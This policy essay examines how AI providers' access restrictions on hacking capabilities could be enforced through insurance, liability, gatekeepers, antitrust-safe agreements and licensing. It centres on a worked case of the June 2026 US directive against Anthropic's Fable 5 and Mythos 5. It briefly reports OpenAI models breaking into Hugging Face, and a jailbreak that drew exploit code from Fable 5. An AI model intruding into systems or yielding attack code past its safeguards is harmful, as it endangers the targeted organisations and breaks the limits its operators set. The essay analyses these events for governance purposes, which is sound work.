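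Insurers can charge companies more for bad practice, as they do in nuclear power. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the assembled chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

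*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the government regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the regulator was inspecting the same plants, and Rees thought INPO's influence depended on the regulator's backing.

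The nuclear operators also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Most were local monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping another operator. Under US law, if an accident exhausts one plant's insurance, every operator in the country has to pay more than $150 million per reactor. AI providers compete directly and don't have to pay for each other's failures.

A compulsory compensation fund could give providers a similar reason to care about one another's checks. Without one, insurers may prefer not to cover the risk at all. Since January 2026, the standard policy wording that many American insurers use has included optional exclusions for losses from generative AI. If a provider can't buy cover, lower premiums can't reward it for good behaviour.

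### Liability and the legal value of compliance

Liability for skipped checks can deter companies from abandoning a standard even when no regulator is watching. Payment-card companies created a similar liability by contract. In October 2015, the US card networks began charging the cost of counterfeit-card fraud to the shop or the card-issuing bank, depending on which had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by March 2019 such fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded.

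Criminals then turned increasingly to online purchases, where the chip gives no protection. An incomplete restriction on AI access would face the same kind of leakage. Liability would also be harder to assign for AI than for cards. A payment record shows which shop accepted the card, but an attacker may have used several models and left no trace of them for the victim to find.

The card networks also impose a general security standard, PCI DSS, on companies that handle card data. They can fine the banks that process a merchant's payments, the banks can pass the fines on to the merchant, and the merchant may lose the right to take cards. Even so, Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that the share of companies fully compliant at an interim check fell from 55% in 2016 to 28% in 2019. Many companies were apparently preparing for the annual assessment and letting their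 security lapse afterwards.

Companies have more reason to comply with a standard if doing so protects them in court. A Nevada law in force since 2010 requires businesses that accept payment cards to follow PCI DSS, and shields those that comply from damages after a data breach unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The EU's code of practice offers a weaker benefit, which is that signatories can use it to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the AI Act, while other providers have to find their own way to show this.

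This kind of legal protection is only as good as the standard it is based on. The retailer Target passed its card-security assessment in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would have limited lawsuits over disasters, such as those that kill 100 or more people. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. But a developer can publish an excellent report and still vet its customers badly. Protection tied to an access restriction should depend on evidence that the provider carried out the required checks on the customer who caused the harm.

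### A gatekeeper that can shut a company out

Web browsers are the clearest case of private enforcement. When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser checks for a digital certificate confirming that the site belongs to the bank. It accepts the certificate only if it comes from a certificate authority that the browser's maker trusts. If an authority loses this trust, the browser rejects its certificates, which makes them nearly worthless to customers.

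In 2011, a hacker broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and created false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt within weeks. Symantec, one of the biggest authorities, got more time. After it issued a series of improper certificates, Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would stop trusting it, but did not finish the removal until October 2018. Removing Symantec at once would have broken many websites for Chrome's users.

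The certificate authorities and the browser makers write their rules together in the CA/Browser Forum, where a proposal needs two-thirds of the authorities' votes and a majority of the browsers'. In 2019, the authorities defeated a proposal to make certificates expire after about 13 months. Apple announced the same limit for its own browser a few months later, and the authorities had to comply because Apple controls the list of authorities its browser trusts.

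The web's certificate system works partly because breaches are easy to find. Certificate authorities record their certificates in public logs, where anyone can look for false ones. An AI provider's customer list is private, so outsiders can't check it in the same way. Browser makers also earn little from selling certificates, whereas cloud companies, the nearest equivalent for AI, often sell models themselves. An AI standard would therefore be better enforced by a gatekeeper that doesn't compete with the companies it can exclude.

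### When a common restriction becomes a boycott

A browser maker that decides on its own to remove a certificate authority runs little legal risk, but several competitors that agree to refuse the same customer may be organising an illegal boycott. AI providers face this risk because a shared access restriction is an agreement, or close to one, not to serve certain people.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the competitive benefits. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have mostly treated boycotts as illegal per se only when powerful companies cut competitors off from something they need without a plausible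 business justification.

A rule that excludes anonymous users from a hacking tool doesn't look like that kind of boycott, but one that excludes rival developers might. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the agreement illegal in 1941 and would not accept the harm from copying as a defence. Developers that jointly refused to serve companies they suspected of distillation would be in a similar position.

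Good intentions do little to protect competitors from antitrust liability. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is unsafe. Just Security warns that a joint decision to limit a model's first release to trusted partners could resemble an agreement to restrict output, and might be illegal per se.

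The antitrust risk depends on what competitors agree on. In a 2014 statement, US enforcers said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of model capabilities, release dates and conditions of use as riskier. Providers could therefore share the signs of an attack, or a common scale for rating jailbreaks, with fairly little risk. They should be much more careful about agreeing on release dates, prices or which customers to refuse.

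US antitrust law gives open standard-setting some protection. A qualifying standards organisation is judged under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, and its exposure to damages is limited. The companies taking part do not get this protection, so they could still face a claim over what they agreed in the organisation's meetings.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by object or effect. Such an agreement is allowed if the companies prove that it brings technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains. The consumer benefit could be difficult to prove, because much of the benefit of keeping hacking tools from criminals goes to hospitals and other potential victims who may not be the providers'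 customers.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also say that a standard will normally be lawful if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, the standard is available on fair terms, and nobody is obliged to comply with it. An access restriction can meet the first three conditions, but the last is difficult to meet because the restriction is meant to bind every provider. One answer is to keep the standard voluntary and let public authorities decide whether to require it.

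### Proposals to protect safety agreements

These legal questions became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow development together and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some safety discussions. The heads of several rival companies expressed support the same day. Four AI subscribers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would give subscribers less for their money, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Customers excluded by an access restriction could bring a similar claim and might find it easier to show harm.

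Antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division suggested existing law was enough but offered to meet any developer with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

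Companies nevertheless have less official guidance than they used to. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) and others urged them to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, consulted antitrust experts in November, and most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The Justice Department can already review a specific proposal and say whether it intends to challenge it. The review often takes months, and a favourable answer would not prevent a private lawsuit.

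The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced in July by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would allow companies to agree to delay or limit the release or use of AI to reduce security risks listed in the bill. Those risks include AI that substantially helps someone build an offensive cyber weapon, so an agreement to restrict hacking tools could qualify. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

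A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. That could be difficult for a provider that also profited well from vetted access. The Justice Department could still seek an injunction if the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

Just Security, whose contributors helped develop the proposal, considers abuse highly unlikely under these conditions, but the bill's safeguards are looser than that suggests. Companies would have to notify the government but not wait for its approval. The notice would stay secret, so a customer might never learn why several providers had turned it away. The bill rules out boycotts in the part on sharing information and assistance, but not in the part on limiting release and use. A better version would publish the general terms of each restriction and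 give excluded customers a way to challenge it.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating that bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Schiff and Banks modelled their proposal on a 2015 act on sharing information about cyber threats, which is itself due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

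The president could also use an existing power under the Defense Production Act to initiate a voluntary agreement for national defence, which competitors could then carry out with much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary and that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably achieve the same goal. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement. President Trump has used this power in his second term for munitions and nuclear energy. It looks more suitable than the Senate bill for an urgent restriction on cyber capabilities, because somebody outside the industry would have to approve the agreement before it took effect. No published court decision has settled how far the antitrust protection extends.

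### When incumbents write the rules

Ferguson's suspicion has precedents dating back decades. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit, a competing product. They recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for them to attend its annual meeting and had them vote the proposal down. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the company leading the campaign could be liable under antitrust law. In another case, two officials of a mechanical engineers' society who had ties to a boiler-parts maker used a misleading interpretation of the society's safety code to suggest that a competitor's product was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable in 1982.

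Even a standard that large AI companies sincerely consider reasonable could exclude newcomers, because compliance has fixed costs. If vetting and monitoring cost at least $5 million a year, they take at least 0.1% of revenue from a provider with $5 billion in annual sales and at least 25% from one with $20 million. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

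The White House Accord began in a similar way. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg discussed regulation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and then circulated a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped recruit signatories. The resulting text is so general that it probably excludes nobody, but the danger of exclusion will be greater when the same companies write the detailed standards.

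The usual way to keep a few large companies from controlling a standard is to let others take part in writing it. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, requires public comment and a right of appeal. For safety standards, it also bars any one interest group from holding more than a third of the seats on the deciding committee. An AI committee could divide its seats among large providers, small providers, customers, security researchers and public bodies. It would work more slowly than a private meeting of six companies, and the large providers would still know the most about their own models.

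An AI forum should allow appeals against exclusion from the group as well as against the wording of its rules. The European Commission investigated the leading ship-classification societies, which inspect vessels and certify them as fit to sail, over concerns that their association was keeping competitors out. In 2009, the association agreed to objective membership criteria, a role for outsiders in its technical work and an independent appeals board. The forum could adopt all three measures without waiting for a complaint.

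A standard that requires providers to reject a set share of test applications with false identities lets small companies use any method that works, whereas requiring a dedicated 24-hour vetting team favours companies that already have one. Small providers could also share an accredited verification service and split its cost. Lowering the requirements for small companies would be riskier, because an attacker needs only one provider with weak checks. Any reduction should therefore depend on what the provider's model can do, not on the company's size.

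## A worked case: the US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, and less than five hours later the company had switched them off for every customer. A government order can work much faster than formal standards, which take years, or the voluntary agreements that AI companies have signed, which carry no penalties.

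### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days earlier, on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The decision depends on how well a model does on a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

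The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to ask whether a model in development was covered, and could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would choose together. Release to the public could come much later.

One clause provides that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Another leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still use its older power over exports to make a company get a licence before sharing sensitive technology with foreigners. Under a third clause, no one has a right to enforce the order in court.

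The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the voluntary design would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, almost eight weeks before the benchmark was due. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters on cybersecurity. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, some of whom had been using its predecessor, Mythos Preview, since April. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute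 and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, and none found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also describes a dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

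Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

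Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Washington time in which the company was told it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, but was given no details.

The formal directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The directive applied to foreign nationals inside the country because US export rules treat giving them controlled technology there as sending it abroad, which is called a "deemed export".

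Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. To be sure of complying, it had to shut out everyone, including Americans, and it had done so by about 10 p.m.

### What the Amazon bypass showed

In Anthropic's account of the report, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and for one of them the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Attackers can use such code, known as a proof of concept, to break in, but defenders also use it to understand what they have to fix.

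Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weights model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A foreign attacker could therefore have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and got the same help, whatever Anthropic did.

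Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but at least one outside specialist who read the Amazon report reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask.

The government did not publish its evidence, so its side comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. In Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026), another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking added that the company at first refused to treat the report as a real problem. Anthropic's side denied refusing to fix anything,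 and the company says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced, which added nothing to what attackers already had. Officials seem to have worried about what else might get through a gap in the filter, since the model behind it could build complete attacks. That worry was reasonable because Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath. But it needed evidence that the technique could reach those stronger abilities, and nobody has published any. Anthropic had the stronger argument, given what is known.

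### How the controls came off

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. The restrictions were first eased on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that more than 100 American companies and institutions stood to benefit. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had used Fable 5 for less than four days before losing access for almost three weeks. Glasswing partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5.

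To achieve this, Anthropic made changes that included the new classifier, which stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding work. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Because weaker models could already do what the bypass had unlocked, the stricter filter probably hindered honest programmers more than it hindered attackers.

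The company also made wider commitments:

- Government partners will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help test them.
- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
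- It will work towards a voluntary standard for all leading developers, including a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

According to DW's summary, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls set out a shorter list of commitments: Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. These commitments are ongoing and go beyond the one bypass that was in dispute. The department kept the right to reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

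### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure before it released its next model, GPT-5.6. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to stagger the launch, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. On 26 June, the day of the partial approval for Mythos 5, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies.

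OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and said only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected such strict conditions.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
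|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A directive backed by civil and criminal penalties | A request |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access in the meantime | No customers for two weeks, then a group of US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 companies |
| Delay for the public | Almost three weeks without Fable 5 | 13 days |

The case for caution was strongest for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. Sol also found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, though it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. But the preview also held back the cheaper Terra, which OpenAI described as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. It is hard to see what the public gained from delaying Terra.

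OpenAI complied but argued that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from everyone, including defenders. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wanted a repeatable procedure for future releases.

### The framework nobody outside could read

That procedure was supposed to come from the executive order. On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline, but would not disclose the contents, although the order had classified only the benchmark and its threshold. An official told Axios that the framework's being unclassified was no reason to broadcast it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

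The next day officials went through the framework with selected companies. Sources described the framework to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It does not cover open models. For the 30-day government review, it calls for high-security storage of the models, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, with no single office in charge. The sources did not know which trusted partners would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify.

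A developer can't tell from those definitions whether its next model is covered, so it has to ask. It may not even have the wording, because the White House did not let companies scan or photograph the document and they were relying on memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026). The final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, even though OpenAI's models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July.

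Companies that the White House left out knew even less. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to release the evaluation framework "baffling" in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). He objected to governing such an important technology through rules that were both secret and voluntary.

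On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government offices to make them disclose the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

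### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner had already argued, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the government's separate steps add up to a licence. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI accepted its "request" two weeks after watching Anthropic lose two products in an evening, and made GPT-5.6 generally available only after the administration had approved it. Conner's think tank leans left, but a person familiar with the June directive also told Axios that it created a licensing regime in practice, because companies would not dare to defy the White House.

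In July, CNBC reported that the government was now also choosing which organisations could use new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the change as requiring the government to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carried CNBC's report. The White House called participation voluntary.

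The denial is correct as a description of the executive order, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement when the controls on Fable were lifted. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The June directive was also a licence requirement, though only for two models. Other leading developers would be unwise to go without permission. The law firm HSF Kramer similarly advised that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary process.

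Security specialists objected mainly to the effect on defenders. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the directive. Its central argument, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), was that defenders had lost their best tools because of an ability that other leading models shared. Stamos said Fable could not search an entire operating system for flaws, and only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully automated attack. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed the letter by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos feared that American companies would stop building models that help with defensive research.

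Free-speech advocates were more concerned with the government's discretion. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told The National that nobody knew what factors officials used to decide who got access. He argued that people who build and use AI keep their constitutional rights to share and receive information and to speak anonymously. Some of Trump's former allies on AI policy also objected. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, called federal policy "increasingly draconian and opaque".

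Few of these critics opposed all government intervention. Conner accepted that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The disagreement is largely about procedure, which is also what people designing such restrictions can learn most about from the case.

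### What a better order would have needed

The directive worked quickly because both models ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The same directive could not have recalled downloaded weights. It also carried penalties, and Anthropic obeyed even though it thought the government was wrong.

The order was fast but poorly targeted. Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries, so the ban on foreign nationals mainly added people from allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so Americans lost access too. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on citizenship, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other companies to consider whether they also need controls on nationality. Such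 records would make the next order narrower, but users would lose the anonymity that Coleman wants to protect, and companies would hold a new store of sensitive data.

An order can avoid some of that harm by relying on facts the provider has already checked. The approval of 26 June did so by covering organisations that Anthropic could identify. If the department had exempted the same organisations on 12 June, American defenders of critical infrastructure would have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout.

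Anthropic also needed to know what standard it had failed to meet. The directive gave no specific details of the government's concern, and according to press accounts, officials asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no current model has. The government can keep its test questions secret and still publish the rule for acting on the results. For example, the rule might be to suspend a model only if a bypass lets independent testers do something that no model already on sale can do, and to lift the suspension once a repair stops the bypass in 95% of attempts. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would not have triggered a suspension under that rule.

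A published rule would also have to apply to Anthropic's rivals. After the shutdown, a customer who wanted the help shown in the Amazon report could get it from GPT-5.5 the same evening. Restricting one company's model in that situation sends its customers to competitors and does little to limit attackers. It may also discourage companies from disclosing flaws. Amazon acted responsibly in telling Anthropic about the flaw, but a company that has seen such a report lead to a shutdown may keep its next finding to itself, or send it to the government to hurt a competitor. Officials should therefore reproduce a reported bypass on several companies' models before they act against one of them.

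Finally, Anthropic had little chance to contest the directive before it took effect, though the legal case against it looked fairly strong. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", because the export rules were not written with publicly available hosted models in mind. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog gave a reason to doubt that access to a hosted model counts as a "release" of technology, since the department has said that merely potential access does not. Within a week, members of Congress raised questions about this new use of the law in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office.

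Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer thinks that may have been the quicker way to get its models back. But customers weren't part of those talks. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had to sue over its own loss of access, and the department lifted the controls within about a week of reports of the lawsuit. A workable appeal process would have to be about as fast as the order, with written reasons within a day or so and a decision by independent technical reviewers within a week. It should be open to customers as well as the developer, because a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason not to complain.

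## Turning the restriction into law through licensing

In June 2026 the Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic get a licence that no published rule required. A licensing law would set out the requirement in advance. A provider would need permission to develop, release or sell access to certain models, and a regulator could withdraw that permission.

The threat of losing a licence changes a provider's incentives more than most fines do. In the earlier two-provider example, a provider that broke the restriction gained 30 at once, and its rival's retaliation then cut its quarterly profit from 100 to 90. Losing its licence would instead cut its quarterly profit from the capability to zero. If detection is certain, the discount factor needed to sustain restraint falls from 0.75 to about 0.23. At a discount factor of 0.75, a one-in-ten chance of detection each quarter is enough to deter a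 violation, even if rivals never retaliate. Suspending the licence for a single quarter also deters a provider with a discount factor of 0.97 if the chance of detection is at least 31%.

A licensing violation is also easier to prove than a misuse claim in a lawsuit, because the regulator only has to show that the provider sold the capability without permission.

The threat of suspending a licence works only if providers believe the regulator will do it. A regulator will hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals use every day, just as Google took more than a year to phase out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates. The regulator can more easily suspend a licence that covers only the restricted capability, because the provider's other customers keep their service.

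### Four designs

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI rules, counts approval, licensing and filing requirements as a single indicator. These requirements give a regulator very different powers, and the timing of each requirement also matters.

| Design | What the regulator must know | Delay | Effect on small firms | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before training | Planned computing power, security and likely capabilities | Before every large training run | None below the threshold, heavy just above it | Nobody can predict reliably what the model will be able to do |
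| Permission before release | Test results, with and without safeguards | Weeks or months for each model | Testing costs and a wait with no income | Queues build up, or approval becomes a formality |
| Notification with a power to stop | What the developer reports, and when to act on it | None unless the regulator steps in | A cheap filing | The regulator acts too late, or never hears of the problem |
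| Licence to serve restricted capabilities | Which capabilities are restricted, and how the provider checks customers | One application, then little for each new model | The cost of vetting, only for firms that sell the capability | A jailbreak releases the capability from a model on general sale |

The campaign group ControlAI proposes three tiers of licence covering both development and deployment above set levels of computing power. Control before training has a clear advantage because a model nobody has trained cannot leak. But the regulator has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, mostly from the computing power planned for its training.

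Requiring permission before release lets the regulator test the actual model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares this with the US approval systems for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. Reactor builders have traditionally needed one permit to build and another to operate. But AI models change much more often than reactors. If five providers each released a model every two months and each review took 30 days, the regulator would have two or three models under review on average, not counting updates.

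Notification burdens honest developers the least. It suits hosted models because a provider can switch them off, but it fails for open weights unless the notice period ends before release.

A licence to serve restricted capabilities fits an access restriction best. The regulator would approve the provider's identity checks, records and safeguards, and the provider could then offer new models to verified users without seeking approval for each one. It could sell models without those capabilities unlicensed. However, the provider would have to test every strong model to find out whether it had a restricted capability, so the law would still need to require it to report the results to the regulator.

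### Rules in China and the EU

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required many providers that serve the public in mainland China to register. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Providers generally wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so what is formally a filing works much like permission before release. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

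Under a technical standard used in the assessments, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. Measuring both errors is sensible, but the standard concentrates on banned political content, discrimination and violations of personal or commercial rights, and covers hacking much less. The measures also do not cover services that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad.

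Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the threshold for systemic risk. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The provider doesn't need permission to release the model and doesn't have to keep a list of approved customers. But under Article 93 the Commission may ask it to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that doesn't comply.

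These powers do little if the Commission doesn't learn of a problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the Act requires may be part of the reason.

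### The bills before the US Congress

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before developers could put their most powerful models on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill as introduced defines deployment as action to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a system outside the developer's custody, which covers API access as well as downloads. Requiring developers to submit models for testing is weaker than requiring the models to pass, but it would give a regulator the information it needs to run a licensing system.

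The main bipartisan proposal of 2026 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. The bill takes up one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as referred to two House committees.

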